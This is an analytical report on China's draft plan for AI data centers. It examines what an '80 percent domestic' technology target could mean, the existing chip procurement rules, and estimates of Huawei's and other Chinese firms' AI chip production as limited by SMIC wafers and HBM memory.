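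## What does "80 percent domestic" mean?

Bloomberg's phrase for the 80% target, "technology such as AI chips", could refer to the number of chips, the money spent, the computing power or all the equipment, so the same data center can meet the target on one measure and miss it on another. Outlets that repeated the story have changed the phrase. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) has "core technology", which might exclude cooling systems, and the Tom's Hardware headline has "homemade silicon", which certainly excludes them.

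### Four ways to count

If the share is measured by number of chips, a data center with 100 AI chips is 80% domestic when 80 of them are domestic, however fast or slow the chips are. An inspector could check this from an equipment list, but an operator could reach the target by buying lots of weak chips. Huawei's Ascend 310, a small chip for inference, would count as much as its far more powerful Ascend 910.

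The domestic share of computing power depends on how fast each chip is. Suppose a domestic chip does 0.8 PFLOPS and a foreign one about 1 PFLOPS, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H200 with 16-bit numbers. The 80 domestic chips then provide 64 PFLOPS and the 20 foreign ones 20, so the domestic share is 64 out of 84, or about 76%. If the foreign chips do 2.5 PFLOPS each, close to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they provide 50 PFLOPS and the domestic share drops to 64 out of 114, or about 56%. With foreign chips that fast, at most seven of the operator's 100 chips could be foreign if domestic chips were to provide 80% of the computing power.

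The domestic share also depends on numerical precision. If the slower foreign chips ran twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the domestic chips ran no faster, the domestic share would fall from 76% at 16 bits to 62% at 8 bits.

The domestic share is different again when measured by spending. If a foreign chip costs twice as much as a domestic one, the 80 domestic chips account for two thirds of the spending on chips. This share changes with prices. An unofficial seller's price for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. If an operator paid three times as much for its foreign chips, the domestic share would fall to 40%, even with the same chips. The operator could also raise the share by overpaying Chinese suppliers.

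The broadest measure includes servers, network gear and cooling. If this other equipment is all Chinese and costs as much as the chips in the cheaper case above, the domestic share of total spending is 83%, even though a third of the chip money goes abroad. The table shows all four measures for the same 100 chips, assuming the faster foreign chip costs four times as much as a domestic one.

| What officials count | Domestic share with foreign chips at 1 PFLOPS | Domestic share with foreign chips at 2.5 PFLOPS |
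|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 80% | 80% |
| Computing power | 76% | 56% |
| Spending on AI chips | 67% | 50% |
| Spending on all equipment | 83% | 71% |

Taken literally, Bloomberg's phrase best fits the broadest measure, because it mentions AI chips only as an example of the technology. But Bloomberg also writes that the plan would effectively squeeze out Nvidia and AMD, and an 80% share of all equipment would not do that by itself. If AI chips took half of the equipment budget and everything else was Chinese, operators could spend 40% of their chip money on Nvidia and still meet the target.

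### One site or the whole network?

The plan would also have to specify whether each data center must reach 80%, or only the network as a whole. With a target for the whole network, two out of ten equally large sites could run entirely on Nvidia chips. That would be more practical than mixing chips at every site, since Chinese and American chips need different software and work poorly together on one training job. A target for each site would be easier to enforce, because officials could judge a project before the others were finished.

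Chips already in use raise a similar problem. If the state connected data centers with 100,000 AI chips, 40% of them domestic, and then added another 100,000, the domestic share would reach only 70% even if every new chip were domestic. A target for everything connected to the network could force operators to scrap working Nvidia chips, so the 80% more likely applies to new purchases.

### When is a chip Chinese?

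A Chinese company can design an AI chip and still depend on foreign factories for the chip's main parts, which are the dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the processor's circuits) and the high-bandwidth memory beside them. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "local suppliers", which suggests that officials would look at which company sells the technology. They would presumably also have to look at least at who designed the chip, because a Chinese firm that sells servers full of Nvidia chips is a local supplier too.

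China already has a stricter definition for government purchasing. In 2025, the State Council's General Office issued a notice on what counts as a domestic product, and suppliers now sign a declaration based on it. In an April 2026 declaration, the supplier Zhangjiagang Ruijing Semiconductor stated that components made in China made up at least 90% of the component cost of a batch of SMIC wafers. It also declared that a key component, the wafer itself, came from a Chinese factory, and that a key process, making the masks that carry the circuit patterns, took place in China. Suppliers give the factory's name and address on the form, but not the nationality of its owner.

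A test like this could disqualify many chips that the Chinese industry calls domestic. If Korean memory made up 40% of a Huawei chip's component cost, the Chinese share could not exceed 60%. A data center with 80 of these chips and 20 entirely foreign ones would have at most 48% Chinese content, assuming all the chips had the same component cost.

The standard may not apply to AI chips yet, though. Notes on the form allow suppliers to leave the cost share, key components and key processes blank until the government's requirements for their product take effect. Government purchasing rules also don't normally cover what companies such as China Mobile buy, so the drafters would have to choose to adopt the standard.

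They have some reason not to. A target based on where chips are made would be much harder to meet and could exclude Chinese designers that use factories abroad, but one based on design alone would leave the network exposed to US controls on foundries and memory. The American rule of November 2026 made this risk more obvious. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese AI chip companies responded by working with more domestic suppliers and developing their own key technologies, and that industry insiders expected the rule could disrupt China's chip supply in the short term. Because the rule concerns foreign factories, it would have caused much less trouble if every "domestic" chip were made in China.

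### The rules China already has

The draft plan's target would join several existing rules, of which the strictest are also the least public.

| Rule | Who issued it | Public text | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% domestic chips, 2025 | Unknown nationally; it began in Shanghai | For Shanghai only | All data center operators or only publicly owned ones; reports differ | Unknown |
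| No foreign AI chips in state-funded sites, 2025 | Unnamed regulators | No | New data centers with any state funding, perhaps only in some provinces | Orders to remove chips or cancel purchases |
| Security review of AI chips, May 2026 | Two state evaluation centers | Yes | Nobody directly | Buyers decide how to use the results |
| Domestic product standard, 2025 | General Office of the State Council | Yes | Government buyers and their suppliers | Signed declarations, with legal liability for false ones |

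The 50% requirement started with guidelines for Shanghai, which called for "adoption of domestic computing and storage chips" at the city's AI data centers to exceed 50% by 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that this had become mandatory nationwide, but PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50 percent of their chips from domestic manufacturers* notes that the report relied on a single unnamed adviser to the industry. PC Gamer applies the requirement to operators nationwide, while OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers* limits it to publicly owned firms. The difference is large because the broader version would cover Alibaba and Tencent.

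Shanghai's wording also shows that a quota's meaning depends on which chips officials count. A data center has many more memory and storage chips than AI processors. If officials count them all together, the result depends mostly on who supplies the memory and storage, and an operator whose AI processors all come from Nvidia might still pass.

The evidence for the bar on foreign AI chips is better, although it also comes from anonymous sources. Reuters had two sources, who did not identify the agencies behind the order and did not know whether it applied nationwide. Free Malaysia Today published the full story as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators told state-funded data centers that were less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or to cancel plans to buy them. They would decide case by case for projects further along.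 The story does not explain how regulators measure completion, so a finished building with empty racks could count as almost complete or barely begun.

Regulators appear to have enforced the order at least once. A private technology company with state funding had to suspend a data center project in a northwestern province before construction began, because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. The order therefore extends beyond state companies, and it could cover most Chinese data centers, since most have received some state money. It applies to Nvidia's H20 as well as the more powerful H200 and B200, according to Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips*.

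### The May 2026 security review

The security review gives buyers a list of approved products but sets no quota. On May 26, 2026, two state evaluation centers, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets, announced that nine Chinese AI chips had passed. The review had previously covered products such as ordinary processors, operating systems and databases, and this was its first list to include AI chips.

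The nine chips come from seven companies. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) lists Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, Alibaba's Zhenwu M530 and M890, and one chip each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. All nine received Level I, the lowest of three levels, and the results are valid for three years.

The evaluators assess both the product and its developer, looking at core technologies, security safeguards and whether the company can keep supplying and maintaining the product, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). These criteria have little to do with speed, so a slow chip could pass if its maker controls the technology and can support it for years.

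A source told the South China Morning Post that chipmakers can choose whether to submit products for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*. A copy of the review's principles posted in the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II* also describes participation as voluntary and leaves buyers to decide how to use the results. The person who posted it adds that national-level data centers are not allowed to buy chips that fail, but cites no source.

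A certificate probably matters more in practice than the review's voluntary status suggests. DIGITIMES describes the review as an increasingly important reference for government agencies, state companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A purchasing manager at a state carrier takes less risk by choosing a listed chip than by having to explain why an unlisted one is safe.

Absence from the May list did not necessarily mean failure. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) notes that Cambricon, a major AI chip designer, was absent, along with Enflame and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin. Yet Cambricon and Huawei were the only AI chip suppliers that Beijing had added in December 2025 to a separate procurement list for Xinchuang, a programme to replace foreign technology in government systems.

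The evaluators published another list on September 20, according to China.com's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026). Tao (2026) reports in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* that Kunlunxin's M100 received Level I and Huawei's Ascend 950 became the first AI chip at Level II. Tao expects Level II to qualify the Ascend 950 for work with sensitive data, such as financial risk control and AI models for government.

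The levels could also help define "domestic." Tao explains that for Level III, evaluators check whether companies carry out the key steps of design, development and production in China. Huawei's Kunpeng 950, an ordinary server processor, has reached that level, but no AI chip has. A chip with foreign dies or memory may well qualify for Level I. The drafters could therefore count any certified chip as domestic at first and require a higher level later, as Chinese factories improve.

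### Would 80 percent tighten or loosen the rules?

An 80% target would be looser than the reported ban on foreign AI chips in new state-funded data centers if it replaced the ban and officials measured it by the number of AI chips. A site with 10,000 AI chips could then have up to 2,000 foreign ones, while the ban allows none. The ban would presumably cover almost every site in the draft plan, since the plan relies mainly on state money.

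But officials could keep the ban and apply the 80% to equipment more broadly, which would let operators spend the remaining 20% on foreign products such as network gear or specialised cooling parts. This would also explain why Bloomberg's sources expected the plan to squeeze out Nvidia and AMD. If the 80% applied only to AI chips, foreign suppliers could still make large sales. Assuming chips took half of the 2 trillion yuan, a 20% share would be worth 200 billion yuan, or nearly $30 billion, over five years.

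The drafters may instead want some flexibility. A 20% allowance would give state-funded sites the kind of exceptions Beijing has made for some H200 buyers since July, such as for training models that developers have struggled to move to Chinese hardware. Beijing would then be relaxing a strict rule because it had proved impractical, while presenting the 80% figure as an ambitious target.

The target could tighten the rules elsewhere. If the 2025 ban applies only in certain provinces, an 80% minimum would be stricter for state-funded sites in the others. State carriers also build data centers with their own revenue. If only the 50% requirement covers those sites now, their maximum foreign share would fall from 50% to 20%. The draft plan does not cover private companies' spending, so the target would probably not affect Alibaba or Tencent unless officials made it a condition of joining the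 network.

Bloomberg's brief description best fits a combination of the two rules, in which foreign AI chips would still be barred from new state-funded sites and the 80% figure would apply to equipment more broadly. On that reading, the draft plan would keep the existing chip rules for those sites and extend the preference for Chinese suppliers to their other equipment.

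## How many AI chips can Chinese factories make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that about a third of them will contain foreign memory that Huawei may struggle to get again. It also estimates that Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, so Huawei's supply problems largely determine how much China can make. Each chip needs dies from a foundry such as SMIC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a memory company. In 2026, HBM is the scarcer part, at least for Huawei.

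### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry takes several months to build the circuits on a wafer. Engineers then test each die with fine probes, saw the wafer apart and discard the dies that failed. A packaging company mounts the working dies and the memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them, and tests the finished chip.

A failure at this late stage can waste two good dies and all the memory. Epoch AI assumes one package in five fails. Even so, packaging is a relative strength for China, where companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for decades.

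Estimates of yield can differ even for the same factory, because analysts may disagree about whether a die with a few broken cores counts as good. Designers often build in spare cores, and a company can sell a die with a few broken cores as a slower model.

### 7 nm-class chips without the newest machines

ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which Chinese factories can't buy, project circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC uses older machines with deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. These can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres in one exposure, but the finest lines in a 7 nm-class chip have to repeat about every 40 nanometres or less.

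SMIC gets around this by multi-patterning. In the simplest version, engineers print every second line and then use another mask to print the lines in between. In another, they coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two narrower lines in its place. TSMC used such methods to make its first 7 nm chips in 2018. ASML's NXT:1980 machines can do this, and export rules still allowed them into some SMIC factories in 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

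Each extra pass takes machine time and adds chances for misalignment or dirt. If a process had 30 extra steps and each left 99% of the dies intact, the factory would lose 26% of them. Lower yield raises the cost of each working die. If a wafer cost $10,000 to process and held 80 dies, each working die would cost about $310 at 40% yield and $625 at 20%.

The penalty gets worse as SMIC moves to denser processes. Its N+3 process has transistors about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm, but multi-patterning probably reduces its yield and efficiency, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce (2025). TrendForce itself estimates yields of around 20% for N+3 and the newer N+4, which explains why so many Chinese designers stay with N+2.

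Huawei has gone ahead with N+3 anyway. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses the process, and Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, does too. Success with a phone chip is weak evidence for AI chips, because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of an earlier Kirin chip's 137-square-millimetre dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density.

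### The production formula

A foundry's potential output follows from four numbers:

chips per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but only about 80 complete dies fit because they are rectangular and the wafer is round. At 40% yield, a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, would make about 1.9 million chips a year (120,000 × 80 × 0.4 ÷ 2).

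Huawei shrank the Ascend 950's two dies to about 400 square millimetres each, and about 143 dies fit on a wafer. The table shows how many chips 10,000 wafers a month would provide in a year, before packaging losses.

| Yield | Ascend 910C (80 dies per wafer) | Ascend 950 (143 dies per wafer) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |
| 40% | 1.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 60% | 2.9 million | 5.1 million |

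The smaller dies should also have a higher yield on the same process. A defect density that spoils 60% of the 665-square-millimetre dies would spoil about 42% of the 400-square-millimetre ones, and output would rise from 1.9 million chips to 4.9 million. But each chip would contain 40% less silicon. Epoch AI thinks yield was probably the reason for the smaller design.

### How many advanced wafers does China have?

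Estimates of how many advanced-chip wafers Chinese factories can make each month differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. In early 2026, two people told Nikkei that China's output of relatively advanced chips was below 20,000 wafers a month, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

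The estimates may differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output, and a factory can install machines long before it uses them fully. But the bank UBS also has a low estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese processes at 22/28 nm and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The 7 nm lines would account for only some of that.

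These figures give a wide range for 2026 output. Suppose half of the advanced wafers go to AI chips the size of the Ascend 950 and the rest to phone processors and other products. With 20,000 wafers a month and 20% yield, Chinese factories could make dies for 1.7 million AI chips a year. With 52,500 wafers a month, the average of SemiAnalysis's figures for the end of 2025 and 2026, and 40% yield, they could make dies for 9 million. If a fifth of the packages fail, the range becomes 1.4 to 7.2 million finished chips a year.

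Patel and colleagues lean towards the high end, calculating that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all of SMIC's dies. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies even if every one worked. They probably meant per year.

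SMIC's financial results are of limited use for estimating how many AI chips it can make. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. His examples were controller chips, specialty memory and BCD chips, which mostly manage power. Data centers need many of these chips, but making them doesn't require a 7 nm process.

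SMIC's ability to raise prices is a better sign of scarcity. After its second quarter, it told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that 15 Chinese chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity in July, and describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

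Patel and colleagues had predicted that SMIC would stop being Huawei's bottleneck by the end of 2025. Both views could be correct. Huawei is SMIC's most important AI customer and can probably get wafers that a start-up can't, so a small designer may be short of dies while Huawei is short of memory.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. The Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 for memory-intensive work, has four larger stacks totaling 96 or 144 gigabytes. US export controls have kept advanced types of HBM from China since the end of 2024.

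HBM starts as ordinary memory wafers. A manufacturer etches tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to make the vertical connections, then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stacks eight or more dies. One bad layer or connection can ruin the stack. If stacking caused all the losses, about 70% of eight-layer stacks would work at a 96% success rate per layer, but only about 25% would at 84%.

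Those two results are close to the actual difference between the market leader, SK Hynix, and its Chinese challenger, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). SK Hynix's yield on HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, is about 70%, and CXMT's is 20% to 30%, according to sources in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In testing, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. The company still planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026 because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

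This schedule is later than earlier reports suggested. On August 31, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) said that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon were testing for possible use in 2027 products. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's simpler HBM3 had also been delayed, to the second half of 2026. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November.

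CXMT has enough factory space to make much more HBM. It is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect it to use about 30,000 a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Digital Today reports a plan for 60,000 in 2026, which looks unlikely because HBM3E production was only about to begin in October.

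Money is one reason for the slow conversion. A global memory shortage pushed CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Almost all its sales were of ordinary memory, which Wang and colleagues say was more profitable than HBM at the time. Making HBM for Huawei would therefore reduce CXMT's profit, at least for now. CXMT may do it anyway, since state investors own more than 30% of the company. Wang and colleagues include government pressure in their forecast.

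Huawei also avoids HBM in some of its chips. The Ascend 950PR, which handles the stage of inference when a model processes the user's input, has 128 gigabytes of memory but only half the 910C's memory speed. Epoch AI infers that Huawei used something closer to LPDDR, the memory found in phones, based on the speed and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities.

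Huawei markets the memory in the 950 series under its own names, HiBL and HiZQ, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Downing adds that Huawei doesn't name its HBM supplier, so outsiders can't tell how much of the faster HiZQ memory is Chinese.

### What remains of the foreign stockpile?

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the American controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that they acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. About 7 million came in the month between December 2, 2024, when the United States announced the controls, and the compliance deadline.

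Epoch AI calculates that Huawei had 45 million gigabytes of memory left at the start of 2026. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million in total, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or about 166 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used roughly 122 million on 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including the memory lost in failed packages. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after further packaging losses, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

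Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung products of sending restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI assumes that all of the distributors' revenue above its normal level came from smuggling, and converts that revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result speculative. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but they didn't rule out others. Reuters' sources said in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the usual price.

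Putting these sources together, Epoch AI arrives at the following output for Huawei in 2026.

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The largest number in the table is a reported Huawei shipment plan, not an independent estimate of production. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now look optimistic. They would need nearly a million working stacks, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of volume production in late November. Epoch AI allowed for a slow start by treating CXMT's wafer figures as year-end rates and adding a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These adjustments cut the estimate by three-quarters, so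 a small error in the timing could change it a lot.

### Output by company

SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates it at 800,000. These are the two most detailed estimates, but they aren't independent because both rely on SemiAnalysis's research into Huawei's memory stockpile.

Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave a far lower figure, telling Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues reject that figure because they estimate that SMIC needed less than a tenth of its advanced capacity to make more than a million dies. Kessler did not publish a calculation, so it is unclear whether he assumed fewer wafers, lower yields or something else.

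Much of Huawei's AI chip output up to 2025 used dies made in Taiwan. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite US controls. That would be enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Particle's *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the research firm TechInsights took 910Cs apart and found TSMC dies with older Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Estimates that include such chips describe Huawei's sales reasonably well but overstate what Chinese factories could have made on their own.

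SemiAnalysis expected the Taiwanese dies to run out by about June 2026. Huawei's 2026 output should therefore be a better measure of how many AI chips SMIC can make, though forecasts of that output vary widely.

| Company and year | Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2024 | 507,000 chips | Patel and colleagues | TSMC and SMIC dies |
| Huawei, 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Kessler | Undisclosed |
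| Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 chips | Patel and colleagues | Dies and available HBM |
| Huawei, 2025 | 800,000 chips | Epoch AI | Dies and available HBM |
| Huawei, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs | Patel and colleagues | CXMT's HBM only |
| Huawei, 2026 | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Bloomberg, via Particle | Huawei's plans |
| Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Epoch AI | All types of memory, reported plans |
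| Cambricon, 2026 | 500,000 chips | Tom's Hardware | Company goal |

The forecasts of 300,000 and 1.5 million chips conflict less than they appear to. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated how many chips Huawei could make once it had only Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's estimate for the same case is similar, at 240,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR. Huawei built this chip with slower memory, an option that Patel and colleagues had mentioned but considered unsuitable for leading language models. The chip is meant for the part of the work that depends least on memory speed.

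Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies are also easy to misread. At two dies per chip, they would make only 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on Epoch AI's total. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders already received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. For 1.5 million chips, that averages $8,000 each, down from about $9,400 in 2025. A lower average makes sense if half the chips have cheaper memory, but it fits less well with the price increases of 20% to 50% that Reuters reported in September for Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Either the revenue forecast came before the increases, or Huawei expects to sell fewer than 1.5 million chips and perhaps use some itself.

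Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports the company's goal and treats SMIC's yield on the N+2 process as the main risk. Memory could be as serious a problem. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes three quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. On those assumptions, all other Chinese designers together would have enough HBM for only about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Cambricon would need foreign HBM or slower memory for most of its 500,000 chips.

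The other designers' output is less clear. T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX all use SMIC's N+2 process, so they compete with Cambricon for wafers as well as memory. Hygon, which makes both ordinary processors and AI chips, is in a similar position if it manufactures in China. If Huawei really accounts for 80% of Chinese AI computing production, the rest of the industry makes about a quarter as much as Huawei.

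### New factories

Nikkei's sources said that China's government wanted to expand production to 100,000 advanced wafers a month by early 2027 or early 2028, and some also mentioned adding 500,000 a month by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Even at 20% yield, 100,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for 17 million Ascend 950s a year, many times the number China could supply with HBM.

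SMIC is expanding its advanced production in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, has started 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. At 5,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, Hua Hong could add dies for about 860,000 Ascend 950s a year. That would help smaller designers most, since they have the hardest time getting wafers from SMIC.

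Huawei is also building factories. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's network of companies spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that these factories could make more than SMIC by 2026, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines when Tom's Hardware described them, and Epoch AI still treated SMIC as Huawei's main foundry in its 2026 analysis.

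### Chinese chipmaking tools

Lithography machines are the hardest tools to replace. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030, so SMIC will probably depend on multi-patterning for the rest of the decade. SMIC can do this with the ASML machines it already has, but each new process generation needs more passes through them, which reduces the number of wafers they can finish in a month.

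Chinese suppliers have better prospects with other tools. SiCarrier, a company that Huawei created to copy foreign equipment, has raised $2.8 billion. Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing machines to assemble HBM stacks, and in March 2026 Naura introduced a machine that joins dies by bonding their copper contacts directly. Such announcements are little evidence of how well the tools work at high volume.

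China can still import much of the equipment it needs to make HBM. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the tools that fill the vertical holes with copper and some of the tools that etch the holes, but not most of the machines for cutting, aligning and bonding. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. Its low yield suggests that it now needs production experience at least as much as it needs more machines.

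### Likely limits in 2027 and 2028

HBM will probably still limit Huawei's chip production in 2027. With the old stockpile gone, Huawei will have to replace the memory that went into 430,000 of its 2026 chips. In theory, CXMT could more than make up for this. If it increases HBM production steadily from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 55,000 at the end of 2027, the wafers used in chips finished in 2027 will average about 32,000 a month, roughly four times the 2026 average. At the same yield and with 96 gigabytes per chip, Huawei could make around 900,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

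This depends on CXMT moving quickly from limited production to tens of thousands of wafers a month, and on Huawei not using more memory in each chip, though it probably will. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). In 2025, Huawei said the Ascend 960 would have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT.

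The same problem could absorb much of the growth in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply that year would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. This implies a domestic supply of about 270 million gigabytes, roughly nine times what the 240,000 chips of 2026 would need. But if each chip uses 288 gigabytes and a fifth of the packages fail, that would be enough for only about 740,000 chips.

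Huawei could again make more chips by using slower memory in some of them, though its roadmap doesn't include this. The supply of SMIC's wafers would then limit production more, and newer designs will also need more silicon per chip. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the N+4 process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. If the rest of the gain came entirely from adding silicon, each chip would need more than three times as much, and a wafer would yield less than a third as many chips. Packaging would also become riskier, since one bad connection could ruin a larger and more expensive chip.

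## How good are the Chinese chips?

Huawei's best AI chips in autumn 2026 had about as much memory as Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024, but did half to three quarters as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. They run large models well, and Chinese companies have trained sizeable models on Huawei chips, but nobody has publicly shown that Chinese chips can handle the largest training runs.

### The chips compared

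Most of the Huawei figures in the table are the company's own, taken from Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 950PR's memory and the 960's link speed come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The computing speeds are for 8-bit numbers, which the 910C handles only as integers.

| Chip | Speed at 8 bits (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) | Power (W) |
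|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | 2 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 | – |
| Alibaba PPU (2025) | – | 96 | – | 0.7 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 288 | 8 | 1.8 | 1,400 |

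The Alibaba row is for a chip that Chinese state television showed in September 2025, not the newer M890. Cambricon discloses much less about its main data center chips than Huawei does, so it has no row. Nvidia's speeds leave out "sparsity", a feature that doubles the advertised number if half the values in a calculation are zero.

Arithmetic speed matters most in training and in prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's prompt. In both, the chip can work on thousands of words at once and use each parameter many times after fetching it. During decoding, the model generates its answer one word at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A 100-gigabyte model could produce at most 40 words a second for a single user on a 950DT and 16 on a 950PR. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decoding and training.

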